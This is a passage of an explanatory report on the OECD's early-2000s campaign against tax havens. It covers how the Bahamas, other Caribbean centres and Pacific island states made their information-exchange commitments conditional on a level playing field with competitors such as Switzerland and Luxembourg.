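# The level-playing-field condition in tax havens' transparency commitments

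## What the OECD asked of tax havens, and why they answered with a condition

In the early 2000s, small offshore financial centres attached the level-playing-field condition to their promises of tax transparency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 30 mostly rich member states, wanted these centres to let foreign tax authorities find out who owned companies and bank accounts there. Many agreed, provided that their competitors, including some OECD members, took on equivalent duties on the same timetable.

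### What an offshore centre sells

An offshore centre is a jurisdiction that sells financial services mainly to non-residents. US senator Carl Levin described the usual arrangement when he opened a hearing he chaired, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001). For a fee, a local lawyer, trust company or bank sets up a company for a foreign client. The company may not do business with locals, and a corporate secrecy law hides its owner. The company opens an account at a local bank, which is covered by a bank secrecy law. The bank then usually keeps the money in its own account at a larger bank in the United States or another big economy. The client is therefore paying for a break in the paper trail, and the money itself need not be held in the offshore centre.

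That break matters to the tax authority in the client's home country. A state that taxes its residents' foreign income depends on them to declare it, unless it has an outside source to check them against. At the same hearing, US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill described the case of John Mathewson, who ran a bank in the Cayman Islands (*Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*). By Mathewson's account, over 95 per cent of his more than 1,000 depositors were US citizens, and the bank held over $150 million when it shut in 1995. US authorities had since convicted more than 20 of the clients of tax evasion, but only because Mathewson helped them, since the United States had no information agreement with the Cayman Islands.

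Nobody knew how much money was involved. Levin put offshore assets at $5 trillion and the annual loss of US tax at $70 billion. Robert Morgenthau (2001), in *Testimony of Robert M. Morgenthau*, cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure of more than $800 billion in dollar deposits in Grand Cayman alone, over twice the amount held by all the banks in New York City. O'Neill thought the evasion was impossible to quantify, which seems the safer view because money deposited offshore is not necessarily undeclared.

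Tax authorities can get round secrecy by exchanging information, either on request or automatically. Under exchange on request, one authority asks another about a named taxpayer or a specific inquiry. Under automatic exchange, authorities send each other account data in bulk every year. An authority that relies on requests must already suspect somebody, and O'Neill said explicitly that a "fishing expedition" fell outside the standard. An agreement to exchange information on request would have helped US inspectors confirm their suspicions about one of Mathewson's depositors, but it would not have given them the other thousand names. Automatic exchange would have provided those names, as long as the bank knew who its customers were.

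The OECD asked the havens only to exchange information on request. The nearest thing to automatic exchange at the time was a European Union plan for members' tax authorities to share data on non-residents' savings accounts after five years. According to The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls*, the plan would take effect only if EU governments were satisfied with progress towards similar agreements with outsiders, including Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the United States. The EU, like the small islands, was evidently making its openness depend on that of its rivals.

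### The 1998 report and the two abstentions

OECD ministers asked in May 1996 for measures against harmful tax competition. The outcome was the OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), which contains four tests for a tax haven:

- no tax, or only nominal tax, on the relevant income;
- laws or practices that prevent effective exchange of information;
- a lack of transparency in how the tax rules work;
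- no requirement that a company do anything substantial in the place where it books its profits.

The OECD treated havens separately from states that raised significant revenue from income tax but offered a "preferential regime", a special low-tax rule for mobile business such as finance. It reasoned that a haven pays for its public services without an income tax, so it loses nothing in a "race to the bottom" and is unlikely to co-operate, whereas a state with an income tax has revenue at risk and is more likely to agree to joint action. The OECD therefore put the havens on a list and gave its members guidelines for reviewing their own regimes and removing the harmful features within five years.

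This argument is reasonable for tax rates but much weaker for secrecy, because a state can fund itself by taxing its own residents' income and still profit from hiding the accounts of other countries' residents. Luxembourg and Switzerland were the obvious cases. Both abstained when the OECD's governing Council approved the report on 9 April 1998, and both declared that they would not be bound by it. Luxembourg complained that the purpose seemed less to counter harmful competition than "to abolish bank secrecy". Switzerland had considered a veto. Its government held that protecting personal data was legitimate, and that a withholding tax, which the payer of interest deducts at source, was a workable alternative to handing over information. It also predicted that the "selective and repressive approach" could make offshore centres more attractive.

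The OECD had called it "critical" to involve as many countries as possible, since otherwise the targeted business would move to places outside the agreement. The abstentions damaged the project because they left two of the OECD's own members outside it.

### Thirty-five havens and 47 regimes

The OECD set up a Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, which began with 47 possible tax havens and cleared six. Another six (Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino) avoided being listed by promising in advance to reform. In June 2000, the OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named the remaining 35, including The Bahamas, Jersey, Panama, Liechtenstein, Nauru and Vanuatu.

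The same publication contains a second list, of 47 potentially harmful preferential regimes inside OECD member countries (the repeated 47 is a coincidence). Switzerland was on it for its rules on administrative companies and service companies, Luxembourg for finance branches, reinsurers' reserves and fund management companies, and the United States for its foreign sales corporations. The OECD thus included its own members, but it listed only specific regimes in them, whereas it listed the havens as whole jurisdictions. It called the members' regimes only "potentially" harmful because it had not yet assessed them. It also put off any conclusion on holding companies, a matter that concerned 13 member countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. The list did not include any bank secrecy laws. Swissinfo's *OECD names and shames tax havens* noted at the time that Liechtenstein was on the haven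 list and that Switzerland, despite its banking secrecy, was not.

Hong Kong and Singapore, which were not OECD members, were on neither list. Yet a few weeks earlier the Financial Stability Forum, a group in which the G7 and four other countries took part, had classed both as offshore centres, together with Switzerland and Luxembourg. *G7 Publishes Tax Haven League Table* (Al Bawaba, 2000) reported that all four were in the top group. The ranking was for the quality of financial supervision, not willingness to share tax data, so it does not prove that the OECD should have listed Hong Kong and Singapore. But it helps explain why a banker in Nassau thought of them as competitors. The OECD itself warned that such economies would gain "an unwarranted competitive advantage" if they did not reform in parallel with its members, and it planned seminars and dialogue for them.

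The OECD planned penalties, which it called defensive measures, for the 35 havens. Member states might refuse tax deductions or credits for transactions with an uncooperative haven, impose withholding taxes on payments to its residents, audit dealings with it more closely, or end their tax treaties with it. Governments were also to consider a haven's status when deciding on non-essential economic aid. Each state would choose which measures to use. Even so, the threat was serious for places whose banks could not function without accounts in the big financial centres, and O'Neill thought that such a threat from 30 large developed countries was inherently "highly coercive".

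The Council fixed the haven timetable in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Implementing the Proposals* (2000). Beside the dates for everyone else, it looked like this:

| | First deadline | If missed | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 listed havens | Promise reform by 31 July 2001 | Automatic place on a list of uncooperative havens, with co-ordinated measures possible from that day | End harmful practices by 31 December 2005 |
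| OECD members with harmful regimes | Remove harmful features by April 2003 | A compliance report to the Council by June 2003; other states may take measures | End benefits for existing users by 31 December 2005 |
| Other economies, such as Hong Kong and Singapore | None | No penalty laid down | Encouragement to reform by 31 December 2005 |

The havens had until the end of 2005 to change their practices, well after the main deadline for members, but they objected to how soon they could be penalised. A haven had to commit itself by July 2001 or face co-ordinated measures, about 20 months before any OECD member could face them. It also had to commit without knowing whether the members would keep their own commitments.

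### The changes of November 2001

The U.S. Treasury had welcomed the June 2000 list under Lawrence Summers, but its position changed when O'Neill took over in January 2001. He objected to anything that looked like dictating other countries' tax rates and wanted to limit the project to exchanging information on request. With support from other members, he had secured the main changes by July 2001, including a first postponement of the deadline, to 30 November.

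The OECD (2001) published the formal text in its progress report on 14 November. Paragraphs 27 and 28 dropped the "no substantial activities" test for deciding which jurisdictions were uncooperative. The Forum had found it difficult to judge whether local activity was substantial enough, and from then on only transparency and exchange of information would count. A jurisdiction could keep a tax rate of zero and still be considered cooperative. This had already been true in practice, since the Cayman Islands had made an accepted commitment without introducing an income tax, and The Royal Gazette reported that an OECD spokesman had told critics the project had "nothing against low tax rates as such". Paragraph 29 allowed jurisdictions that had already signed to review what they had promised under the abandoned test.

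In paragraphs 31 and 32, the OECD's Committee on Fiscal Affairs, which ran the project, acknowledged that penalising havens before members raised "concerns regarding a level playing field". It agreed not to apply co-ordinated defensive measures to uncooperative havens any earlier than to OECD members with harmful regimes, which in practice meant not before April 2003. Paragraph 33 moved the deadline for commitments to 28 February 2002, and paragraph 34 extended the time for drawing up an implementation plan from six months to twelve.

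Paragraphs 36 to 38 set out what a commitment now involved. On transparency, a jurisdiction would give up secret tax rulings and negotiated tax rates, require companies to keep proper accounts (with exceptions for small or purely local ones), and make sure that its authorities could find out who really owned any entity and what was in its bank accounts. On exchange of information, it would create a legal mechanism for answering requests relevant to a specific tax inquiry, in both civil and criminal matters. It could no longer refuse requests on two common grounds: in a criminal case, that the conduct was not a crime under its own law, and in a civil case, that it had no use for the information in its own tax collection. If those grounds had remained, a country with no income tax could have refused nearly every request.

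Paragraph 32 gave the centres limited protection. It governed only when members could impose co-ordinated measures, and the next sentence preserved each member's "sovereign right" to act alone at any time. It did not oblige Switzerland or Luxembourg to answer requests about bank accounts, and both countries recorded that their 1998 abstentions still stood. Belgium and Portugal abstained as well.

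The International Tax and Investment Organisation (ITIO), which small and developing economies had formed in March 2001 to respond jointly to the OECD, noticed this gap immediately. In a statement published by the Bahamian financial services board (BFSB), the head of the ITIO's secretariat, Lynette Eastmond, welcomed the concessions but asked whether OECD members would explicitly confirm that they would abide by the standards they demanded of small economies. With four abstainers out of 30, she said, the playing field looked "even less level". Her count was a little unfair, because Belgium and Portugal had abstained only from the 2001 report and still stood by the earlier ones, as the OECD's questions and answers, reproduced in New Zealand Inland Revenue's *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), make clear. But she was right about Switzerland and Luxembourg, the competitors that mattered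 most.

A centre that refused to sign risked penalties from the countries where its clients and its banks' own deposits were, but one that signed and opened its records while others kept theirs closed could lose clients. O'Neill had told the Senate that some jurisdictions were wary of effective exchange with the United States for this reason. Gabriel Makhlouf, who chaired the OECD's fiscal committee, conceded that "financial services are extremely mobile" (BFSB, *Commitments, Sanctions, International Dialogue*, 2002). Both sides relied on assumptions about how clients would behave. The OECD had admitted in 1998 that the data did not allow a detailed analysis of how low-tax jurisdictions affected other countries' revenues, let alone of what those jurisdictions would lose by reforming.

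A conditional promise kept a centre off the list of uncooperative havens without exposing it to rivals that had promised nothing. It also suited governments that did not want to reform, because a commitment that depended on Switzerland doing the same might not take effect for a very long time. By May 2002, according to BFSB, most of the listed havens had made commitments on condition of a level playing field and seven had refused, while Switzerland and Luxembourg continued to resist pressure to exchange information for tax enforcement.

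## The Bahamas and other Caribbean centres: promises tied to their competitors, 2000 to 2002

The Bahamas made its commitment 21 months after appearing on the OECD's list of June 2000. In July 2001 its finance minister, Sir William Allen, said that the country had "not signed on to any OECD initiative", according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *The Bahamas* (2001). One reason he gave was that the OECD's approach was uneven. On 28 February 2002, the last day for commitments, Allen announced in *OECD Harmful Tax Practices Project* (2002) that the OECD was still considering his draft. The OECD accepted the wording on 15 March.

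By then the OECD would have found it hard to reject a condition about equal treatment. At the end of a meeting in Australia on 5 March, Commonwealth heads of government had called for standards and timelines "no more onerous than those for OECD members". The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *The Bahamas Reaches An Agreement With The OECD* (2002) pointed out that the prime ministers of four OECD members (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) supported the call.

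### What the Bahamas promised

The Bahamas committed itself to exchanging tax information only on request. It would negotiate agreements covering criminal tax matters by 1 January 2004 and civil ones by 1 January 2006. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Q&A Relating to The Bahamas´ Agreement with the OECD* (2002) assured clients that requests could cover only tax years beginning in or after 2004 for criminal matters and 2006 for civil ones, and that a foreign authority would need sufficient evidence to support its request. A German client who had hidden income in 1999 would therefore have been safe from requests about that year, even if the Bahamas had met its whole commitment on time.

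Signing did not oblige the Bahamas to give information to anyone. The board called the commitment a framework from which the country "may negotiate" tax information exchange agreements (TIEAs), which are bilateral treaties for exchanging information on request. By August 2002, the official description was even looser. According to Mondaq's *Accounts Filing Auditing Requirements OECD Proposal*, the Bahamas had "agreed to enter into dialogue on a number of issues".

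Even this much depended on six conditions. The attorney general, Alfred Sears, went through them at a business seminar in 2003, and Mondaq's *Bahamas Monitoring Level Playing Field Conditions* contains his account:

- The OECD keeps the Bahamas off any list of uncooperative havens and does not subject it to co-ordinated defensive measures.
- The Bahamas protects its economic interests and fiscal autonomy in all negotiations. For this it needs a level playing field among all OECD members and those non-members that compete with it materially in cross-border financial services.
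- OECD members impose defensive measures on non-compliant members and non-members alike.
- The Bahamas takes a full and equal part in the Global Forum, where OECD members and committed centres were to design the detailed standards.
- The Bahamian parliament approves the detailed implementation of anything that Bahamian law does not already provide for.
- Exchange of information on savings for civil tax purposes waits until international standards exist.

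For this class of information, the last condition made the Bahamas wait for the European Union. Sears connected the condition with the EU's talks on taxing savings, which involved Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria inside the Union and, among others outside it, Switzerland and the United States. The EU was itself waiting for those last two countries.

### Which competitors, which duties, and who decides

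Allen stated the central condition in *Statement On The Agreement Of A Commitment* (2002). Treaty negotiations could take place if all the countries "with which The Bahamas is materially in competition" had "assumed obligations equivalent to those assumed by The Bahamas".

This leaves the set of competitors open. The test of material competition in Allen's sentence could apply to OECD members and non-members alike, and then a member with little offshore business, such as Turkey, would not matter. Sears and the board counted every OECD member and applied the test only to non-members, so any one of 30 governments could hold up the Bahamas' commitment. The board gave Switzerland, Hong Kong, Singapore and "various states within the U.S." as examples of competitors. Its chief executive, Wendy Warren, had mentioned Delaware in *OECD INITIATIVE* (2002).

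The condition was hard to meet for Delaware because no single government could satisfy it on the state's behalf. *Assessing the Playing Field* (Stoll-Davey 2007), a study for the Commonwealth Secretariat, explains that the US federal government exchanges tax information with other countries, but the states typically control what companies must record about their owners. The federal government could therefore have signed every agreement the OECD wanted and still been unable to provide the names of Delaware companies' owners.

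"Equivalent" obligations are just as hard to define, because a country can assume an obligation by signing a letter or by changing its law. Warren had wanted the Bahamas to move only after its biggest rivals had "agreed and implemented similar changes". Allen's formula requires less, since a rival's signature would satisfy its plain wording. The board gave clients both versions. In one answer the Bahamas waits for other countries to implement equivalent rules, and in another it waits for them to "agree to meet similar standards and timelines".

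If a signature was enough, Singapore could have met the condition with a letter as conditional as the Bahamian one, and two centres waiting for each other would both have counted as committed. If implementation was necessary, two such centres could have acted only by agreeing on a date and changing their laws together.

The prime minister, Hubert Ingraham, gave a third version, saying the Bahamas would not accept obligations "more onerous or burdensome" than those of all its competitors. Under both his version and Allen's, the least cooperative competitor determined how far the Bahamas had to go. But Ingraham's limited the Bahamas' obligations to what that competitor had accepted, while Allen's removed them entirely unless the competitor's were equivalent. Suppose Switzerland had agreed to answer requests in criminal cases and refused in civil ones. The Bahamas would have owed nothing under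 Allen's formula, because the Swiss obligations would not have been equivalent. Under Ingraham's, it would have had to exchange information in criminal cases only.

Allen asked for parity in both standards and timelines. Before the deal, Warren had complained mostly about timing. She objected that the 12 months a committed centre had for its implementation plan would run out before OECD members had to comply in April 2003. Her objection was weaker than it looked, because the 12 months were only for drawing up the plan. She could have pressed harder on bank secrecy, where Switzerland and Luxembourg had accepted no date.

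Neither Allen nor Sears named anyone who would judge whether the condition had been met. The board told clients that the Bahamas would not implement the agreement if others' failure to take equivalent action threatened "our economic interests". Only the Bahamian government could decide whether those interests were threatened, so in practice it would judge for itself whether the condition had been met. Sears said that the government "continues to monitor developments within the OECD".

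The Bahamas also had little to fear if the condition was not met. Asked whether major competitors would sign similar agreements, the board replied, "Yes, or the Agreement does not become effective." If the agreement did not take effect, the Bahamas would keep its existing law. Putting the country back on the list would have broken the first of the six conditions and released the Bahamas from its commitment a second time. The OECD had also agreed not to take co-ordinated measures against havens before it took them against its own members.

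### Earlier and later letters

The centres that committed in 2000 had not bargained like this. Bermuda wrote to the OECD before the June list came out. Its finance minister, Eugene Cox, promised to take whatever measures were "necessary to eliminate any harmful aspects of Bermuda's regimes" for financial and other services, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Under OECD Pressure Bermuda, Others To End “Tax Haven” Practices* (2000). The promise did not mention competitors, and it committed Bermuda to little because it left open which aspects were harmful.

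The Cayman Islands committed at about the same time. The Isle of Man at first refused to commit unless Switzerland and Luxembourg received the same treatment, but it relented in December 2000. The OECD (2000) announced that the Isle of Man and the Netherlands Antilles would eliminate harmful practices by the end of 2005, and mentioned no condition about competitors.

The reasons these centres committed early are hard to establish. Bermuda may have depended less on secrecy than a banking centre did, and as a British territory it may have felt more pressure from London, but the Cayman Islands was a British territory with a very large banking business, so neither explanation covers every case. The early centres gave up a bargaining position but gained a say in the rules. In November 2000 the OECD began a dialogue on standards with the first six to commit, and Malta, one of the six, co-chaired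 the group that wrote the model TIEA of 2002. The Bahamas joined too late to review the model before it was finished, as BFSB noted. Stoll-Davey found that several of the later signatories refused to treat the model as an international standard because they had not helped to write it, which gave some of them a further reason to hold back. Committing early did not make a centre indifferent to parity, since Stoll-Davey's sample of ITIO members included the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man.

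Jersey and Guernsey, which signed identical letters announced on 27 February 2002, are the best comparison with the Bahamas. Mondaq (2002) reported that the letters emphasised the level playing field and rested on the assumption that jurisdictions failing to make equivalent commitments, including OECD members, would face defensive measures. This was weaker than a precondition, because nothing in the reported terms made the commitments lapse automatically if the assumption proved false. If Switzerland had refused and faced no defensive measures, Jersey could have complained that the basis of its commitment had gone, but the commitment would still have stood under those terms.

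Jersey also insisted on "full reciprocity" in its TIEAs, meaning that the other party must have the same or equivalent provisions for exchange. Unlike the level-playing-field condition, reciprocity makes Jersey's duty to answer France depend on what France will do for Jersey, not on what third countries such as Switzerland do. Reciprocity is of little use to a centre without an income tax, because it has few tax inquiries of its own to make. A reciprocal treaty with a client's home country also doesn't address the centres' worry about losing clients to third countries.

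Several other Caribbean governments signed around the deadline. Antigua and Barbuda only just met it, according to International Tax Review's *Caribbean tax haven commits to OECD reforms*. Accountancy Age's *Bahamas and OECD in tax agreement* also reported commitments from Grenada and St Vincent. The British Virgin Islands missed the deadline by about a month. The OECD (2002) announced the territory's commitment on 3 April, giving the end of 2005 as the date for reform and mentioning no condition.

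It is less certain than in the Bahamian case whether these four governments put the condition into their letters or only into speeches. Ronald Sanders, who negotiated for Antigua and Barbuda, wrote in *The fight against fiscal colonialism* that all the small jurisdictions complied "on the condition that the OECD would establish a level playing field". "All" is too strong, given Bermuda's letter and the seven centres that refused. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Caribbean Countries Have Earned The Right To Compete In Global Financial Services* (2003) summarised his argument but referred to "most targeted jurisdictions", and it gave the condition in nearly the same words as the Bahamian one. The Caribbean governments may have shared a formula, which would be unsurprising after a year of joint work in the ITIO, or a Bahamian author may have described the other letters in Bahamian terms.

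| Centre | Date | Position on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | 2000 | No condition in the undertaking quoted by Insurance Journal |
| Cayman Islands | 2000 | No condition reported |
| Isle of Man, Netherlands Antilles | December 2000 | No condition in the OECD's announcement |
| Jersey, Guernsey | February 2002 | Written emphasis on a level playing field; written assumption that defaulters would face penalties |
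| Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, St Vincent | Around the February 2002 deadline | General accounts of a condition; place in the letters uncertain |
| The Bahamas | March 2002 | Written precondition, with five others |
| British Virgin Islands | April 2002 | No condition in the OECD's announcement, which is weak evidence either way |

### Would the business move?

Allen defended the condition by writing that if countries did not observe parity, business would "migrate from one financial services centre to another" and defeat the OECD's own aims. He was claiming both that the Bahamas would lose money and that its sacrifice would be useless, because the hidden accounts would still exist elsewhere. The second claim was the better argument to put to the OECD, which had no particular reason to care about Bahamian profits but had been warning about relocation since 1998.

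The prediction had some historical basis. Stoll-Davey described how the United States, in 1963, taxed the purchase of foreign securities through its Interest Equalisation Tax to keep capital at home. Banks in London found that they could lend dollars more cheaply than banks in America, and set up branches in the Caribbean, where they paid less for premises and staff and faced no exchange controls or interest rate ceilings. US banks followed them. Between 1965 and 1975 the number of their overseas branches rose from 180 to 732, and the number in the Caribbean centres from five to 164. US regulation had clearly helped to create a banking industry in the Caribbean. But these banks were escaping limits on what they could charge and lend, and branch counts are little help in predicting whether a client with an undeclared account would respond to a TIEA by leaving at once, or would stay because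 a request was unlikely to concern him.

The small centres' limited share of the market made the problem worse for them. Stoll-Davey cited estimates that OECD members provided about 80 per cent of financial services to non-residents. If that is roughly right, even if every listed haven had opened its records, most of the market would still have been subject only to whatever the OECD's own members chose to do.

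She also argued that the United States was partly responsible for the Caribbean's lack of information exchange. Many former British colonies had belonged to a tax treaty with the United States that provided for both information exchange and relief from double taxation. Around 1983 the United States ended many of these arrangements, often unilaterally, and many of the islands then exempted non-residents' income from tax so that investors would not be taxed twice. The OECD now generally offered a TIEA, which required information exchange but gave no relief from double taxation. This makes the centres' resistance easier to understand, since they would face the drawbacks of openness without the investment that a full treaty might bring. Her account is contestable (the paper was first presented at an ITIO meeting), and it explains the absence of treaties better than it explains the laws that made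 bank secrecy a selling point.

Makhlouf, the chair of the OECD's fiscal committee, answered the concern about relocation by saying that co-ordinated measures against uncooperative centres would prevent them "from gaining an economic advantage". This implied that a centre could safely open its records first, because penalties would stop its clients from profiting by moving. The argument is sound if the penalties are credible, but they were not very credible in early 2002, when they were still at least a year away and O'Neill wanted them only as a last resort. The Bahamas had good reason to ask the OECD to commit to penalties against everyone, including its own members.

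### A worked example

A government that fears business will move to other centres and one that only wants to keep its secrecy business will both ask for a level playing field. An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

In this invented example, a centre makes $100 million a year in profit from non-residents. If it opens its records while its rivals stay secret, it loses $40 million of that profit because clients who want secrecy go elsewhere. If all the centres open their records, it loses only $15 million because clients who leave have no secret alternative. If only its rivals open their records, it gains $10 million from their former clients. A centre that refuses to comply also bears the cost of sanctions. The table shows the resulting change in yearly profit, in millions of dollars, for three levels of sanctions.

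| Cost of sanctions | If rivals stay secret | If rivals open up | What the centre prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Comply: −40; refuse: −20 | Comply: −15; refuse: −10 | To refuse whatever rivals do |
| 30 | Comply: −40; refuse: −30 | Comply: −15; refuse: −20 | To comply only if rivals do |
| 45 | Comply: −40; refuse: −45 | Comply: −15; refuse: −35 | To comply whatever rivals do |

With sanctions of 30, the condition is sincere, because the centre would refuse to comply alone but would comply once its rivals had. This is true whenever the loss from sanctions is smaller than the loss from complying alone (40) but larger than the loss when everyone complies plus the gain from being the last secret centre (15 + 10 = 25). With sanctions of 20, the centre is free-riding, and it will look for a new excuse when its rivals open up, such as another competitor or a late timetable. With sanctions of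 45, it would comply unconditionally if the OECD insisted, but it asks for the condition because it loses nothing by asking.

All three would sign a conditional letter if the OECD accepted one. While its rivals stay secret, a centre that signs avoids sanctions and loses nothing, which is better than every figure in the second column. The OECD therefore could not tell from a signature which kind of centre had signed. Even the sincere centre may not want the condition met, because it is $15 million better off if its rivals never give up secrecy.

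The Bahamas could have made its sincerity easier to judge by naming its competitors, fixing a date and letting an outsider decide whether the condition was met, but it did not. A sincere centre gives up little by accepting such terms, while a free-rider loses most of its excuses. However, the OECD was in no position to demand a precise list of competitors, because Switzerland and Luxembourg would have been at the top of it.

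The Bahamas responded differently to the United States and the OECD. It signed a TIEA with the United States on 25 January 2002, seven weeks before the OECD accepted its conditional commitment. Antigua and Barbuda had signed one in December 2001 and the Cayman Islands in November, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *U.S. and Bahamas Conclude TIEA and OECD Removes Barbados from its List*. The Bahamian agreement used the same 2004 and 2006 starting dates as the later commitment to the OECD. Sears complained in 2003 that the OECD could show no tangible evidence of progress towards a level playing field, yet in December of that year parliament passed the law to carry out the American agreement. Bahamian banks needed dollar accounts, so a refusal to Washington would probably have belonged in the bottom row of the table.

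Other countries had to wait until September 2009, the date of the next TIEA on the Bahamas Financial Services Board's list, which is with Monaco. Ingraham, who was prime minister again, had prepared for this in March of that year by announcing that his government was "satisfied that much progress has been made" towards the level playing field it had sought in 2002 (Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Bahamas Reaffirms 2002 Commitment* (2009)). The Bahamas had first required equivalent obligations for every competitor, but it now accepted "much progress", as judged by itself. The G20, the group of the largest economies, had just backed the OECD standard, so the growing risk of refusing may have mattered as much as anything the Bahamas' competitors had done.

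## Pacific centres: the Cook Islands, Niue and Samoa sign, Vanuatu, Nauru and the Marshall Islands hold out

Seven Pacific island states were on the OECD's list of June 2000. Their leaders complained about Switzerland and Luxembourg much as the Caribbean centres did, but the Pacific states had smaller offshore businesses and fewer officials to carry out a promise. By the end of April 2002 the Cook Islands, Niue and Samoa had promised to exchange information, while the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Vanuatu had not. Tonga had avoided the choice by closing its offshore business.

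### What the business was worth

The best figures are for Vanuatu. In *Offshore financial centres and internal development in the Pacific islands*, van Fossen (2002) drew mainly on central bank reports and warned that many of the numbers had changed substantially on revision. In 2000 the offshore centre spent about $21 million locally, equal to 8.7 per cent of GDP. The share had reached 16 per cent in 1992, and in 1990 and 1991 the centre earned more foreign currency than all the country's goods exports. Some of this money left the country again to pay for imported computers and expatriates' shopping. Expatriate staff earned an average of $59,900 a year and indigenous staff $7,400, which was still high by local standards.

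Offshore finance mattered to Vanuatu, but the other islands seem to have earned little from it. Sharman (2005), in *South Pacific tax havens*, found it puzzling that Pacific governments defended their offshore sectors so vigorously when returns were meagre and costs were rising. Van Fossen's work suggests part of the reason. In a very small state, an offshore centre's promoters can buy influence over the government with modest contributions, so the centre may have powerful defenders even if it raises little revenue.

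The Pacific also has better evidence than the Caribbean that business moves when one centre comes under pressure. Norfolk Island, an Australian territory, had 1,571 registered companies in 1971, about one for every resident. Australia applied new anti-avoidance rules to the island in July 1972, and the volume of bank transactions fell by over two-thirds in three years. According to van Fossen, clients leaving Norfolk brought a significant part of Vanuatu's early business.

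Some clients may have moved from the Cook Islands to Vanuatu in 1995, when a New Zealand inquiry was examining tax deals in the Cook Islands. The number of international companies registered in Vanuatu rose that year from an estimated 700 to 1,800, then fell to about 1,000 in 1996 after a financial scandal and political unrest there. These clients evidently found it easy to move, although company counts are a poor guide to how much money moved. Vanuatu had introduced this type of company only in 1993, so the number would probably have grown even without the inquiry.

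### Who would answer the requests?

To answer a request about a trust, a government needs a record of who is behind it, a law that overrides the trust company's duty of secrecy, and an official who can check the request and obtain the papers. Most countries set these up to collect their own income tax, but Vanuatu and Nauru had no income tax.

The Cook Islands did have a tax collector, but its officials were stretched. The country's Money Laundering Authority, set up in 2000, consisted of the commissioner for offshore services, the financial secretary and the police commissioner, according to Mondaq's *International pressure*. Negotiations with New Zealand on the country's first TIEA began in 2004 and took five years. At the signing, the Cook Islands' financial secretary, Sholan Ivaiti, thanked New Zealand's tax department for drafting both the agreements and the necessary changes to the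 law (*Financial Secretary Speech on signing of TIEA*, 2009).

Limited capacity does not explain every delay. In a 2009 Mondaq country-by-country review, lawyers quoted a clause in Samoa's International Companies Act that barred disclosure to a foreign government if it was likely to make the company liable for tax. Samoa had promised seven years earlier to exchange tax information. Repealing the clause would have required a vote in parliament, which is much less work than running an exchange office.

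The gap between the islands has since widened. The OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026) lists the Cook Islands as "Largely Compliant" on exchange of information on request. Niue had so little experience exchanging information that reviewers could assess only its laws, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information*. From 2029, they will review how it handles requests.

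### Tokyo, Fiji and Auckland

The Cook Islands' prime minister, Terepai Maoate, complained at a conference in Hawaii in January 2001 that the OECD's consultation with his country had amounted to a list of questions and a half-day visit by one foreign tax official (Maoate 2001, *Pacific Islands Economies in an Era of Globalization*). He also accused rich countries of attracting investors with their own zero-tax policies and subsidies.

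Maoate argued that the OECD had misunderstood what the Cook Islands sold. Its main product was the asset protection trust, which shelters property from creditors, and its main customers were Americans, who got no tax break from it and still had to file US returns. "Where is the harmful tax practice?" he asked. This is a fair defence of the honest customers, but the US authorities would still have depended on a dishonest one to declare the trust. The argument also did not address New Zealand's complaint, which was about New Zealand companies.

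In February a joint task force of OECD members and haven governments failed to reach agreement in Tokyo. Talks with the Pacific governments continued in Fiji and then in Auckland, where New Zealand hosted them from 9 to 11 July. According to the New Zealand delegation's summary in Inland Revenue's *OECD tax haven work* (2001), Maoate attended the Auckland talks, as did Niue's deputy premier, Vanuatu's finance minister and officials from Nauru, Samoa and Tonga. The summary does not mention anyone from the Marshall Islands.

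The islands welcomed the changes O'Neill had won, but generally felt they did not go far enough. The OECD confirmed that it was not trying to stop small jurisdictions from exporting financial services, and acknowledged that they needed technical help, which the islands called urgent. The summary records no offer of money or staff.

New Zealand was hardly a neutral host, since it belonged to both the OECD and the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's intergovernmental body, and gave aid to several of the islands, as did Australia. Because the OECD's plan extended to non-essential aid, these two countries had more leverage than most. Neither the Auckland summary nor New Zealand's later announcements mention any threat to cut aid, but the islands' ministers knew who their donors were, and any pressure could have been private or unspoken.

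New Zealand also had a grievance over the "Winebox" affair, named after a box of leaked documents. A commission of inquiry had investigated deals that prominent New Zealand businesses had made through the Cook Islands, and it ordered the accounting firm KPMG in New Zealand to produce papers held in its Cook Islands office. As Mondaq recounts, the companies concerned asked the High Court of the Cook Islands to forbid this, and it did so in 1995 because disclosure would have broken the islands' secrecy law.

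Australia had already acted against Norfolk Island. Terry Dwyer, an economist at the Australian National University who defended tax competition, wrote that it would be surprising if the Australian Treasury had welcomed Vanuatu as a replacement. Dwyer also pointed out that Britain set up Vanuatu's centre in 1970, when it ruled the islands jointly with France, to give the country an industry that could support it after independence.

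Australia and New Zealand, the islands' most important neighbours, had offshore businesses of their own. Australia taxed some banking for non-residents at a lower rate, and New Zealand exempted certain non-residents' trusts from tax, according to Rawlings (2005), in *Responsive regulation, multilateralism, bilateral tax treaties and the continuing appeal of offshore finance centres*. This weakened their case against special tax rates, but not necessarily against secrecy. In March 2002 both prime ministers also backed the Commonwealth's call for equal standards, and so accepted the principle of a level playing field.

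### Three promises in three weeks

The Cook Islands signed first. The OECD (2002) announced on 27 March that the country would make its tax and regulatory systems transparent and establish effective exchange of information by the end of 2005. The announcement contained no condition. In Inland Revenue's *Cook Islands to co-operate with OECD tax haven work* (2002), New Zealand's revenue minister, Michael Cullen, welcomed a commitment to "a full exchange of information".

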